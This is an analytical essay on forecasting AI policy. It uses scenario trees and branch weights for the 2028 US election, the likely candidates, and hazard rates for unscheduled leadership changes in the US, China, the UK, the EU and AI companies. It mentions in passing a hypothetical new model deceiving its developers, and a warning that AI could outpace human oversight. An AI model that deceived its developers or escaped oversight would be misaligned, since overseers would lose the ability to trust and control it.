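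AI makes the same mistake likely in 2028. A crash in AI shares would hurt the Republicans, so a chart of share prices and Republican odds would seem to show that investors fear a Democratic president. A writer who wants to know what a result implies for the following years should use the conditional gap, while someone deciding whether to donate to a candidate needs the causal gap. If a scenario tree has already split on the job shock, the writer should estimate the gap again inside each branch, and in the example it is zero in both.

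### The case that the president matters greatly

An American president can act on AI companies without a new law, and Trump has already done it several times. According to the blog post *The Wrong Lever*, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes in June 2026 to cut off foreign users from two models. Quartz (2026) reports that the administration also designated the company a supply-chain threat after it refused to give the Pentagon open-ended authority to use its models for autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that Trump has set up the equivalent of a licensing regime without explicit authority from Congress, in which he decides what standards new models must meet, who gets early access and when companies may release them.

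The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, also lets a president direct private industry in the name of national defence. Biden's 2023 order used the Act's information-gathering powers to make AI developers report to the Commerce Department, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. In a later commentary on a Pentagon threat to use the Act against Anthropic, the institute cautions that whether the Act would allow this depends on exactly what the government demands, since Congress wrote its powers of compulsion for steel mills and tank factories. Congress has to keep renewing the Act, and the extension in force during that dispute ran only to September 2026. A writer who gives the 2029 president these powers is assuming that Congress will have renewed them.

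In *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, Seth Herd says he thinks a president who was sincerely worried about AI could easily slow its development and force companies to adopt safety measures. He expects the executive to act first because the other branches are slower, with Congress approving afterwards, if at all. He compares this to a company producing a new superweapon, where almost everybody would find it natural for the government to take control of security and sales.

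Lawyers are more doubtful. A 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI concluded that existing powers would not be enough for full oversight of advanced AI. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) write that an agency's authority has to come from Congress. They also argue that restrictions on releasing a model openly, or on offering access to it online, would count as prior restraint. This means stopping speech before it happens, which American courts are very reluctant to allow. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, has asked the administration to name the legal authority behind its export-control orders on models, the standards it applies and the recourse companies have, according to Fortune (2026).

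The government's power is also limited in practice. It can order a company to withdraw a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it has no similar control over a model that anyone can download. *The Wrong Lever* cites Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as a rival to the best Western systems.

These legal doubts make any strong policy less likely to survive, but they probably widen the gap between one president's policy and another's. Officials have to run a licensing system set out in statute whoever is president. If the system instead rests on one administration's reading of export law, a successor can quickly drop it, tighten it or apply it to different companies.

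### The case that any winner ends up in the same place

The other view is based on pressures that every president faces, the first of which is China. In a 2025 interview, the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President Vance whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. A Democratic president would get the same intelligence briefings and face the same question.

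AI companies are the second pressure. They helped persuade Trump to call off his first order on testing models, two weeks before he signed a similar one. They also have reasons to compromise with a government. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the leading companies saw cooperation with the White House as a way to avoid harsher measures, and that in May Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test powerful models. That arrangement would suit a president from either party.

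The third is public opinion. Herd cites a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute in which about three times as many people were concerned about AI as were excited about it. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by roughly ten to one, and the pollsters described the differences between the parties as negligible. Fortune reports that much of Trump's own movement favours AI regulation. But the issue mattered more to Democratic voters. In the NBC News exit poll that MeriTalk cites, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

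Trump is the best evidence that AI policy converges whoever wins. He came into office promising to remove rules, and by mid-2026 his government was testing new models and had forced two off the market. *Locked Down* argues that this will continue. It concedes that officials often half reverse such measures, but holds that part of them usually remains and that the direction is always towards tighter control of information and more concentrated power. Just Security disputes that Trump changed course. It reads the June order as typical of how he governs, through alliances with self-interested business leaders and broad discretion. That reading gives reason to expect that a different president would have written a different order.

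People who agree on a policy in principle can also differ widely on the details. Euronews (2026) reports that Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, all want the public to own part of the AI industry. Sanders wants that share to be 50%. According to R&D World, Altman told Sanders that he supported the idea but not a 50% share, and Trump had said only that his team would "look into" it. A scenario timeline that marked public ownership as "yes" on every branch would miss most of what the next president will decide.

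The two sides are probably right about different policies. The table below applies the formula to four policies, using a 65% chance of a Democratic president. The policy probabilities are illustrative.

| Policy | If a Democrat wins | If a Republican wins | Branch weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The government tests leading models before release in 2030 | 90% | 80% | 2% |
| Congress passes a licensing law by January 2031 | 35% | 15% | 5% |
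| The Justice Department is challenging state AI laws in 2030 | 5% | 70% | 48% |
| The United States and China agree to slow AI down by January 2033 | 10% | 8% | 0.1% |

The election result matters little for testing, because a Republican administration has already adopted it and Democrats want more of it. The licensing law probably needs votes from both parties in the Senate. A deal with China depends on Beijing as much as on Washington, and a Republican president might find it easier to win domestic support for one. The result matters more for the lawsuits against states, because the president can pursue them without anyone else's consent and the parties are far apart on them. A timeline about state regulation should therefore branch on the 2028 result, while one about testing could follow a single path through the election.

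### What the likely candidates have said and done

*Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) finds that the front-runners already differ clearly on AI. A commenter on Herd's post reviewed the candidates with the best market odds, and the table below combines that review with more recent reports.

| Possible candidate | Record on AI | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JD Vance (R) | Has read *AI 2027*; has tended to dismiss safety concerns; now warns that unregulated AI could make Americans "wage slaves" | Comment on Herd's post; Sky News Arabia's *دون إعلان ترشحه.. فانس يرسم ملامح خلافة ترامب* |
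| Marco Rubio (R) | Almost no statements on AI; a long record of hostility to China's government | Comment on Herd's post |
| Jon Ossoff (D) | Pressed the White House science office to require screening of DNA orders, against AI-assisted bioweapons; attacked "the titans of Silicon Valley" on election night | Comment on Herd's post; MeriTalk |
| Gavin Newsom (D) | As governor of California, vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a weaker one in 2025 | Comment on Herd's post |
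| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (D) | Proposed a national halt to building data centres and a ban on exporting AI chips to any country | Comment on Herd's post |
| Mark Kelly (D) | Proposed a fund, paid for by the AI industry, for displaced workers and infrastructure | Comment on Herd's post |
| Ro Khanna (D) | Called for a federal AI agency and criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models | *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026) |

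Newsom's AI policy is the easiest to forecast because he has had to sign or veto AI bills. His 2025 law, SB 53, requires developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent. It limits fines to $1 million per violation, which is very little for companies of this size. A President Newsom would probably sign a federal version of that law, and his veto of SB 1047 suggests that he might resist a much tougher one.

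Ocasio-Cortez is an example of a candidate whose AI policy is stricter than her beliefs about the technology would suggest. Her proposed moratorium would last until Congress passed a long list of laws, including job protections and government review of models before release. Few candidates have proposed anything that would slow AI more. Yet the commenter describes her as dismissive of the technology, which she has called a bubble. Herd thinks she might do good anyway, because rules against replacing workers would also slow progress towards more dangerous systems. It is less clear how she would respond to a secret warning that a new model was deceiving its developers.

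Vance has moved the furthest in public. In a speech at Samford University in Alabama after the midterms, he said that AI could bring great prosperity but also enormous inequality, according to Sky News Arabia. Trump has presented himself as AI's champion. Vance hasn't said whether he will run, and he avoided a direct break with Trump, so the speech is better evidence of what he thinks Republican voters want to hear than of what he would sign as president.

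Democrats changed their tone on AI within weeks. In late August 2026, *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reported that the party's likely candidates were avoiding Sanders's call for a pause. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within a day, at least 22 elected leaders, mostly Democrats, had responded by calling for regulation. They included Khanna, Kelly, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois and Senator Chris Murphy. By the end of October, *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) described AI anxiety as a Democratic rallying cry for the presidential race.

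One resignation changed what half a dozen possible presidents were willing to say about AI. An August estimate of how much their policies differed would have been out of date by October, and the election is still two years away. A signed or vetoed bill should therefore count for much more than a statement, and a statement that loses a candidate some support should count for more than one that pleases everybody.

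### The primaries, and whether to branch on party or person

Herd expects both nominees in the 2028 general election to talk about caution, because voters dislike AI, and he thinks this talk won't show which of them means it. He concludes that the real choice comes earlier, in the primaries, where both parties will have open contests. He therefore thinks people who care about the issue should spend the time until the end of 2027 finding or persuading candidates in either party. The post *2028 should not be AI safety's first foray into politics* (2025) makes a similar case for starting early, and suggests that a presidential candidate run on a shared AI platform with congressional candidates from both parties.

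The main objection is that too few voters care about AI. One commenter cites a poll in which about a third of voters named the economy as their top issue and 7% named immigration, while too few named AI to register. On AI, 22% agreed more with Democrats, 23% agreed more with Republicans, and 51% had no preference or saw no difference. The commenter expects Vance to win the Republican nomination by avoiding offending either economic populists or technocrats, and thinks Democratic leaders will probably unite behind one candidate, as they did in 2020 and 2024. AI would decide few votes in either contest.

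Herd concedes most of this. He accepts that AI probably won't be among voters' top one or two concerns by the primaries, and says he should have framed the post as preparation for a possibility. But he notes that voters' priorities are so scattered that AI could matter to them as much as immigration without a huge shift in opinion, and that this would be enough to change what candidates promise and whom they hire. Candidates with no firm view tend to start believing what they keep repeating, and advisers who are truly worried about AI would push them further. If party leaders choose the nominee, people can persuade them instead. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations goes further in *The Coming AI Backlash*. He expects AI to be the most important issue of the 2028 election, though he admits that it was missing from Gallup's list of voters' top concerns when he wrote.

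Another commenter fears that a candidate who mentions AI safety in a speech will use it to attack the other party, making a shared worry partisan. Herd agrees that this could easily happen if one party takes up the cause first, and suggests concentrating on conservatives to keep the balance. The commenter who surveyed the candidates doubts that anybody can promote an unknown politician to the presidency in two years, since markets gave the 10 to 20 leading contenders a combined chance of more than 80%. Herd accepts this too, and says that he mainly means persuading people who could already win.

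Two readers also disagree about how much a president's personal view of AI would matter. One argues that a president who came to see AI as a threat to his own family would act against it even if voters were indifferent and the companies spent billions on lobbying. The other replies that every interest group believes a president would support its cause if he only understood it, and that successful politicians have learned to ignore such groups. If the first reader is right, AI policy depends most on one person's private judgement, which can't be inferred from his party.

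With more than two possible winners, the branch-weight formula gives the variance that the result accounts for as the sum of each winner's probability times (a − q)², where a is the chance of the policy under that winner. Suppose that each party is as likely to nominate someone who would fight for the licensing law as someone who wouldn't, and that the choice doesn't affect who wins in November. The numbers are illustrative and average out to the 35% and 15% in the earlier table.

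| Winner | Chance of winning | Chance of a licensing law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democrat who fights for it | 32.5% | 50% |
| Democrat who doesn't | 32.5% | 20% |
| Republican who fights for it | 17.5% | 25% |
| Republican who doesn't | 17.5% | 5% |

The winner's party explains 4.5% of the variance, and which of the four people won explains 13.5%. In this example, a timeline that branches on party alone misses two thirds of the variance the result could explain. The difference shrinks if each party's candidates mostly agree. It would disappear for the lawsuits against states if every Republican would bring them and no Democrat would.

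How a scenario should describe the election's winner depends on the policy. The winner's party is enough for disputes that already divide Democrats from Republicans. For a licensing law, or a president's reaction to an alarming new model, a writer in 2026 does better to describe the winner by what he or she would do, such as "a Democrat who wants licensing", than to pick a name. The writer can add names in the spring of 2028, once the primaries have shown which description fits each nominee.

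## When an unscheduled change of leader matters more

Donald Trump may not finish his term, and the winner of the 2028 election may not finish theirs. A writer who branches a scenario only on scheduled dates assumes that each leader stays in office until the next election or party congress. To check that assumption, the writer has to estimate the probability of an unscheduled change of leader and compare that change with an election.

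### From a historical record to a probability

Since the US presidency began in April 1789, about 237 years ago, nine presidents have left office before their terms ended. William Henry Harrison, Zachary Taylor, Warren Harding and Franklin Roosevelt died of natural causes. Assassins killed Abraham Lincoln, James Garfield, William McKinley and John F. Kennedy, and Richard Nixon resigned.

The hazard rate is the chance per year that an event with no fixed date happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate h stays constant, the chance that the event happens within t years is 1 − e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718. Counting from December 2026:

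- Hazard rate: 9 ÷ 237 = 3.8% a year
- Chance before 20 January 2029, 2.14 years away: 1 − e^(−0.038 × 2.14) = 7.8%

With only nine exits to go on, and assuming they are independent, the true yearly rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 1.7% to 7.2%, which puts the chance of another exit before January 2029 between about 4% and 14%. There were no exits in the first 52 years, nine in the next 133 and none in the 52 years since Nixon. Better medicine and tighter security are good reasons to think the rate has fallen. The present gap doesn't prove that it has, because a constant rate of 3.8% would leave a given stretch of 52 years empty about one time in seven.

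Trump's age points the other way, since he is 80. Official mortality tables give the average number of years that people of each age have left, and the yearly chance of death follows from that. In the Florida Department of Children and Families' *Life Expectancy Table*, which uses American death rates for 2021, a man of 73 has 11.82 years left and a man of 74 has 11.21. If nobody died at 73, the first figure would be exactly one year larger than the second. It is only 0.61 larger, and the shortfall gives the chance of dying at 73:

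(1 + 11.21 − 11.82) ÷ (11.21 + 0.5) = 3.3%

The 0.5 assumes that men who die at 73 live for half of that year on average. The same calculation gives 4.4% at 76. The chance of dying rises by about a tenth with each year of age, so it is a little over 6% at 80. That gives Trump about a 14% chance of dying before January 2029. The figure is probably somewhat high, because Covid raised death rates in 2021. In the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses 2023 death rates, male life expectancy at birth is 75.8 years, up from 73.5 in 2021. A president also gets much better medical care than the average man of 80. But a mortality table doesn't cover resignation or removal. An estimate of 8% to 14% seems defensible.

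Xi Jinping is 73. By the same table, he has a 3.3% chance of dying within a year and about a 23% chance of dying before the party congress of autumn 2032. These estimates use American death rates, which are only a rough guide to a Chinese leader's risk, and they leave out the possibility of a coup or voluntary retirement.

Parliamentary systems change leaders far more often, because a governing party can replace its prime minister without a general election. Britain has done this 11 times since the 1945 election, most recently when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer in July 2026. That is 13.5% a year, more than three times the American rate, and five of the 11 changes came after 2015. Canada has done it six times since 1945, or about 7% a year. Britain must hold its next general election by August 2029. At the post-war rate, there is about a 31% chance that it changes prime minister again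 before then.

### How leaders leave office

*Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, describes a dataset that records how each country's effective leaders gained and lost power, whatever their formal title. It covers 188 countries from 1875 to 2004, and a University of Rochester update extends it to 2015. The following table leaves out leaders still in office in 2004 and three whose exits are unknown.

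| How the leader left | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regular, under the country's rules and customs | 1,955 | 69% |
| Irregular, such as a coup, revolt or assassination | 577 | 20% |
| Natural death | 184 | 6% |
| Deposed by another state | 72 | 3% |
| Retired because of ill health | 60 | 2% |
| Suicide | 5 | 0.2% |

The average leader stayed about four years, so the 3,025 periods of rule in the data total roughly 12,600 years. Dividing the exits by those years gives annual rates of about 1.5% for natural death and 4.6% for irregular removal. All non-regular exits together come to about 7% a year, nearly twice the American rate.

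The regular exits include many more unscheduled transitions. Archigos groups election defeats, term limits and voluntary retirements together, so a prime minister whose own party forces a resignation counts as a regular exit. Another dataset, *Regular Turnover Details*, was created partly to separate these cases.

Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken counted 1,184 exits by national leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000. Of these, 310 followed a lost election and 178 a term limit, together 41%. Another 222 leaders were deposed, 131 retired voluntarily and 105 died in office. Some of the retirements probably came at the end of a term, but about half of the leaders still seem to have left on dates that nobody could have predicted from a political calendar.

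Archigos also records what happened to leaders in the year after they lost power. Of those who left in a regular way, 93% went unpunished. Of those who left irregularly, only 19% did, while 43% went into exile, 18% went to prison and 20% were killed. A ruler who expects punishment has good reason to stay as long as possible and to distrust potential replacements. Leaders who had come to power irregularly were also over three times as likely as others to lose it that way, so after a coup a writer should raise the hazard rate for the next leader.

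### What follows when a leader dies by chance

Countries often change leaders when things are going badly, so it is hard to isolate a new leader's effect by comparing a country before and after the change. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying only leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. Such deaths usually have nothing to do with the state of the economy, so whatever changes afterwards is probably due to the new leader.

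They found 57 such deaths with enough economic data and compared each country's average growth in the five years before the death with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. They then tested whether these changes were larger than the country's usual fluctuations. The variance of the changes was 31% larger than it would be if leaders made no difference. That implies that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth every year, which is a very large effect. When they treated each death as if it had happened five or six years earlier, the effect disappeared, as expected.

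Economic growth changed enough after the deaths of 29 autocrats to imply a leader effect of 2.1 percentage points a year, but it did not change detectably after the deaths of 22 democratic leaders. Among the autocracies, the effect was strong in the nine without political parties and undetectable in the 15 with them. These groups are very small, but the pattern makes sense if parties and legislatures limit what one person can do.

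Growth is a demanding test of a leader's influence, as Jones and Olken acknowledge, because a leader can change many policies without moving the whole economy. A new president could reverse every rule on chip exports without visibly affecting the national accounts. Jones and Olken therefore looked at policies too. They found that inflation changed after the deaths of autocrats, but found no persuasive evidence of a change in government spending, trade or armed conflict. The negative result on trade policy is weak because the tariff data covered only 16 of the deaths.

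Growth after these deaths was as likely to improve as to get worse, and the average change was almost exactly zero. So the deaths of powerful leaders matter, but the study doesn't help predict whether a particular death will raise or lower growth. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate each leader's contribution separately and found that few had a statistically significant effect on growth. This evidence can justify a separate branch for China after Xi, but not a claim that his successor would be more cautious about AI.

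Jones and Olken's later study, *Hit or Miss?* (2009), compared assassination attempts that killed a leader with attempts that failed. Both kinds tend to happen in similar countries at similar times, and whether an attempt succeeds is largely luck. According to NBER's *Do Assassinations Change History?* (2008), a summary of an earlier version, a country whose autocrat was killed was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the following year than one whose autocrat survived. Killing a democratic leader produced no substantial change in institutions.

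### How large a policy gap makes up for a small chance

A succession with an 8% chance can still deserve a branch if the successor would do something very different. The comparison with an election uses the top half of the branch-weight formula, p(1 − p) times the square of the policy gap, because the bottom half is the same for any one policy. Take the earlier illustrative election, with odds of 55:45 and a gap of 30 percentage points:

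- Election, as before: 0.0223
- Succession: 0.078 × 0.922 × gap² = 0.0719 × gap²
- The two are equal when the gap is √(0.0223 ÷ 0.0719) = 0.56

For an unscheduled change of leader to matter as much as the election, a policy's chances under the president and the successor would have to differ by 56 points, for example 20% under the president and 76% under the vice president. Parties rarely put two people that far apart on one ticket. The required gap shrinks as a change of leader becomes more likely.

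| Change of leader | Chance | Policy gap needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US president before January 2029, from the historical record | 8% | 56 points |
| US president before January 2029, from the mortality table | 14% | 43 points |
| Xi's death before the 2032 congress | 23% | 35 points |
| British prime minister before August 2029, from the post-war record | 31% | 32 points |

For a typical policy, the 2028 election matters more than the chance that Trump leaves early, but this can change if the election comes after the decision. Suppose the United States has to decide by July 2028 whether to seek a pause in AI development, and the chance that it does so is 20% under Trump and 40% under a successor (both illustrative). The November election then has no weight for that decision. The chance of a succession before July 2028 is about 6%, which gives it a branch weight of 1.3%. That is still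 a poor reason for a separate branch, because an incident is much more likely to change the president's mind first, as incidents repeatedly did in 2026.

An unscheduled change of leader can also matter more where one person decides policy without much constraint, because a replacement can change more of it. If there is no agreed successor, the fight over who takes over can stall or reverse decisions. Sometimes the person next in line under the rules already disagreed with the previous leader.

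### An American vice president takes over

If Trump left office early, Vice President JD Vance would become president that day, without the ten-week wait that follows an election. The cabinet, the agency heads and the existing orders on AI would all stay in place, which would keep the policy gap small at first. Vance has sounded warier of AI than Trump, but he would inherit Trump's advisers and depend on Trump's voters. If a policy had an illustrative 30% chance under Trump and 40% under Vance, the succession would have a branch weight of about 0.3%.

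An illness that left the president alive but unable to work would be more complicated. Under the 25th Amendment, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can declare the president unable to serve, and the vice president then acts as president. If the president disputes this and they insist, Congress has up to 21 days to decide, and keeping the vice president in charge takes two thirds of both chambers. Such a dispute during an AI emergency could matter more than any difference between the two men's views, because companies might not know whose orders to follow. Removal by impeachment is less likely, because conviction needs 67 senators and the Democrats will have 56.

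Some past successors have broken sharply with the party that elected them. After John Tyler replaced Harrison in 1841, he twice vetoed bills for a national bank, a priority of his own Whig party's leaders. All but one of his cabinet resigned, and the party expelled him. Andrew Johnson, who replaced Lincoln, fought the Republican Congress over the rights of freed slaves. Both men were former or current Democrats whom another party had put on its ticket to attract different voters. A presidential nominee in 2028 could similarly try to reassure voters worried about AI by choosing a running mate who wants to slow it down. At the historical rate, the winner has about a 14% chance of leaving office before the four-year term ends, so the running mate's record on AI is worth checking in the summer of 2028.

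The larger effect of a Vance succession might be on the election. Since 1948 the president's party has won eight of the 12 elections with the sitting president on the ballot, a far better record than without one. Of the five vice presidents who inherited the office after 1900, four went on to win a term of their own. The odds of a Republican win should therefore be higher on this branch than the 35% that markets gave after the midterms. If Vance took over after 20 January 2027, he would serve less than two years of Trump's term, so he could still be elected twice under the Constitution and be president for much of the next decade.

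### China without an heir

Xi holds the three top posts in China, and they wouldn't all pass automatically to the same person. Under the state constitution, the vice-president, Han Zheng, would become president, but that is the least powerful of the three posts. The other two, general secretary and chairman of the Central Military Commission, have no designated successor. The Central Committee, already thinned by the purges, would have to choose a new general secretary.

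In *After Xi*, a 2021 report from CSIS and the Lowy Institute, Jude Blanchette and Richard McGregor argued that Xi had strengthened his own position by abolishing the presidential term limit and declining to name a successor, but had also dismantled the power-sharing norms that made an orderly handover possible. Their scenarios ranged from a peaceful transfer of power to a split in the leadership if rivals forced him out.

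Later work has mostly agreed. Asia Society's *Xi Jinping's Succession Dilemma* expects Xi to rule until he dies. It predicts a disorderly succession because competing networks of officials can bend the party's rules to suit themselves. Jost's *After Xi*, a *Foreign Affairs* article with the same title as the 2021 report, points out that even the last handover, from Hu Jintao to Xi, set off rumours in Beijing of coup attempts and tanks in the streets. The rumours may have been false, but they spread even though the party had lined up Xi as successor years earlier.

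Analysts disagree about how much policy would change. An essay in The Asan Forum argues that Xi is steering China in a direction set before he took power, and that the important question is whether his successors share the same assumptions about stability at home and influence abroad. Jones and Olken's results give this view some support, since they found no effect on growth when autocrats died in countries with political parties. The Asia Society also expects some policies to continue under a new leader. China's push for self-reliance in chips and AI is a likely example, because nearly everyone at the top of the party seems to want it.

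China's history is the main reason for doubt. Jones and Olken report that growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% after he died in 1976. Mao's chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, arrested Mao's radical allies within a month of taking over. But the change in growth came from Deng Xiaoping, who pushed Hua aside about two years later and began the market reforms. A scenario in which Xi dies in 2028 should therefore allow for a second change of leader by 2030, and the first successor may have little influence on AI policy.

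A succession could affect China's negotiations with the United States more than its domestic AI policy. A leader with rivals would find it hard to let American inspectors into Chinese data centres, as *AI 2040* requires. But a new leadership might want calm abroad while it settled its own affairs. Stalin's successors agreed to an armistice in Korea less than five months after he died. Because a succession could make a deal either harder or easier, a single "after Xi" branch with one assumed policy would imply more certainty than we have.

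An agreement that Xi had already signed might not bind his successor either. Goemans and colleagues looked at 122 repeated international crises to see whether an earlier settlement made the challenging side more willing to compromise. If the same leader was still in power, that side refused to give way in 41% of the crises that had an earlier settlement and 72% of those that didn't. Under a new leader the figures were 43% and 53%, a difference that chance could easily explain, and they concluded that a settlement loses its force when the leader changes. This is only mild evidence that a US–China agreement on AI would lose its force after a change of leader, because only 47 of the crises were under new leaders, and new leaders were about as willing to compromise as the old ones where a settlement existed.

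If Xi names an heir at the 2027 party congress and puts that person on the military commission, Xi's sudden death would be less dangerous and would probably leave a smaller policy gap.

### Canada and Britain: party revolts

A leader can lose power without dying or breaking any rule, and this has affected AI policy in two countries. Canada's government introduced an AI and data law in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. The bill was still in a parliamentary committee on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau, under pressure from his own party, announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued. This ended the session, and every unfinished government bill lapsed.

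Parliament could have voted to revive the bill in a new session. But Mark Carney, who became prime minister in March, called an election the day before Parliament was due to return, which removed that option. The bill had many critics and might have failed anyway. Still, the procedure ended it before there was a new leader, so a writer who waited for the successor's policy would have placed the branch two months too late.

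In Britain the change of leader was quick. Ball (2026) recounts in *How Will Andy Burnham Handle Tech Policy as UK Prime Minister?* that Burnham, then mayor of Greater Manchester, won a seat in Parliament in the early hours of a Friday in June and by Monday lunchtime was the overwhelming favourite to be prime minister. Ball called him something of a blank slate on technology, but expected him to keep Starmer's planned ban on social media for under-16s because he had backed the idea before Starmer did.

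Burnham also inherited Labour's unkept promise of a binding law on the most powerful models. Hansen, who wants stricter rules, writes in *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI* that Starmer's government had abandoned the pledge for a much weaker "Regulating for Growth" bill.

For the first two months the new prime minister changed little. In September 2026 he told the United Nations that Britain would act as an "honest broker" in writing global standards for the most advanced AI, and his officials threatened AI companies with legislation if they didn't give Britain full visibility of new models, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. But he didn't join an initiative led by Norway and Finland that more than 20 countries supported. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, thought the prime minister should have joined. He suggested that Britain wanted to stay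 close to Washington partly because its AI Security Institute has special access to American models. That access would have given any other prime minister the same reason for caution.

The larger change came at the end of November. On 28 November the work and pensions ministry said a cyberattack had forced it to take services offline, the latest in a series of attacks on British institutions, according to Smout and Piper's *UK PM Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI*. Two days later Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and set out four guardrails, including human control of AI systems and independent checks on developers. He also wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a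 line in the sand*. Mediafax's *Premierul britanic avertizează că inteligența artificială ar putea scăpa de sub controlul* quotes his summary of a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned him that, on the current path, AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

The commentators in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* mostly credit this change in British AI policy to the attack and the letter, and describe AI as a largely peripheral issue for Burnham when he took office four months earlier. Matching policy to the dates of prime ministers would instead credit his arrival. Starmer would have received the same letter, faced the same attack and taken over the same G20 presidency. He might have responded with less enthusiasm, but the difference in policy between them is probably small so far. It would grow if Burnham passed the binding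 law that Starmer had let drop.

The British case also shows a problem with estimating the gap from party revolts. A party usually removes its leader because something is going wrong, and that problem may change policy anyway. Jones and Olken avoided this by studying leaders who died in office. A writer who counts what new prime ministers did in their first year will credit them with some changes that would have happened without them.

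### The president of the European Commission

The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission, but not its president alone, by passing a motion of censure. The motion needs two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members. In July 2025 a motion against Ursula von der Leyen's Commission got 175 votes in favour and 360 against. Two more failed that October, with 179 and 133 votes in favour. No censure motion has ever passed, although Jacques Santer's Commission resigned in March 1999 over a report on fraud and mismanagement, when it expected to lose such a vote.

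Santer and Franco Maria Malfatti, who left in 1972 to stand in an Italian election, are the only Commission presidents to have resigned partway through a term. Two resignations in about 69 years is 2.9% a year, which gives an 8% chance that von der Leyen leaves before her term ends in October 2029. That matches the American figure, but the consequences would be different. A Commission that loses a censure vote handles only current business until governments and Parliament agree on replacements, who serve out the old term. Choosing a Commission took almost six months in 2024.

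The main effect on AI would therefore be a delay in new proposals. A censure in early 2027 could leave nobody able to propose another change to the AI Act before the high-risk rules begin in December. That would hurt companies hoping for another postponement and help people who want the rules enforced on time, even if the next president agreed with von der Leyen.

### The head of an AI company

Chief executives have no fixed terms, so every change at the top of an AI company is unscheduled. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days the board appointed Emmett Shear as interim chief executive. Shear had publicly favoured slowing AI development a great deal, so one of the world's leading AI companies suddenly had a leader whose policy views were far from his predecessor's. Nearly all of OpenAI's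 roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

OpenAI's board had the legal power to replace Altman but couldn't make the replacement last. A scenario in which a company changes course because it gets a new leader should therefore explain why staff and investors would accept the change. Hazard rates help little here because the leading AI companies are young and have had few changes of leader. A writer could reasonably use a rate well above the American president's 3.8%, but any precise figure would be a guess.

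## Building, pruning and updating the tree

A scenario tree becomes too big to write after only a few elections. Suppose a writer branches at four dates and allows three outcomes at each:

- China's party congress in 2027: Xi stays and names an heir, Xi stays without one, or somebody else takes over
- The US presidential election of 2028: the winner wants strict AI rules, would accept them or opposes them
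- The European Parliament election of 2029: the next Commission tightens the AI Act, keeps it or loosens it
- The US midterms of 2030: the president's party ends up with both chambers of Congress, one or neither

Splitting three ways at each of four dates gives 81 paths. The writer needs three new chapters after the first date, nine after the second, 27 after the third and 81 after the fourth, or 120 in total. The political calendar to January 2033 has ten elections and party congresses, and splitting three ways at each would give 59,049 paths, though few people will read more than about ten.

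### The procedure

The writer first picks one policy and an end date, because a date that matters for one policy may be irrelevant to another. The example here is a federal law that would stop developers from releasing the most powerful AI models until a government agency approves them, and the question is how likely Congress is to enact it by 20 January 2033.

1. List the dates. Include every election, party congress and end of term before the end date, in any country whose government could affect the policy.
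2. Drop the dates that fail one of the four questions, on openness, policy differences, timing and unscheduled events. Dropped dates can stay in the story as milestones.
3. Place each split at a stage, such as the nomination, the vote or the winner's first acts.
4. Attach probabilities to the outcomes, and to the policy on each path. Every estimate should take the earlier part of its path as given, since a wave of job losses in 2027 would change the odds for 2028.
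5. Merge branches that lead to the same policy. Two winners from different parties can share a branch if the policy is about equally likely under both.
6. Hold back a share of the probability for unscheduled transitions and incidents. If the share is 20%, multiply every other path by 0.8.
7. Name the signposts. For each split, write down an observable event, a deadline and how the event would change the estimates.

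### Merging and cutting

A writer can also shrink a tree by setting a minimum probability and deleting every path below it. Suppose, for illustration, that the three outcomes at each of the four dates have chances of 70%, 20% and 10%, and that the dates are independent. The most likely path has a probability of 0.7⁴, or 24%. Only nine of the 81 paths reach 3%, so a 3% minimum leaves a tree small enough to write.

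Those nine paths cover only 65% of the probability, though. The other 72 are each unlikely, but there is a 35% chance that one of them happens.

Merging first avoids most of this loss. If the Chinese congress and the European election make no difference to the policy, merging their branches leaves nine paths instead of 81. The same 3% minimum then removes three paths with a combined probability of 5%. The writer can fold those three into the nearest surviving branch and average the policy's chances, so that the total stays at 100%.

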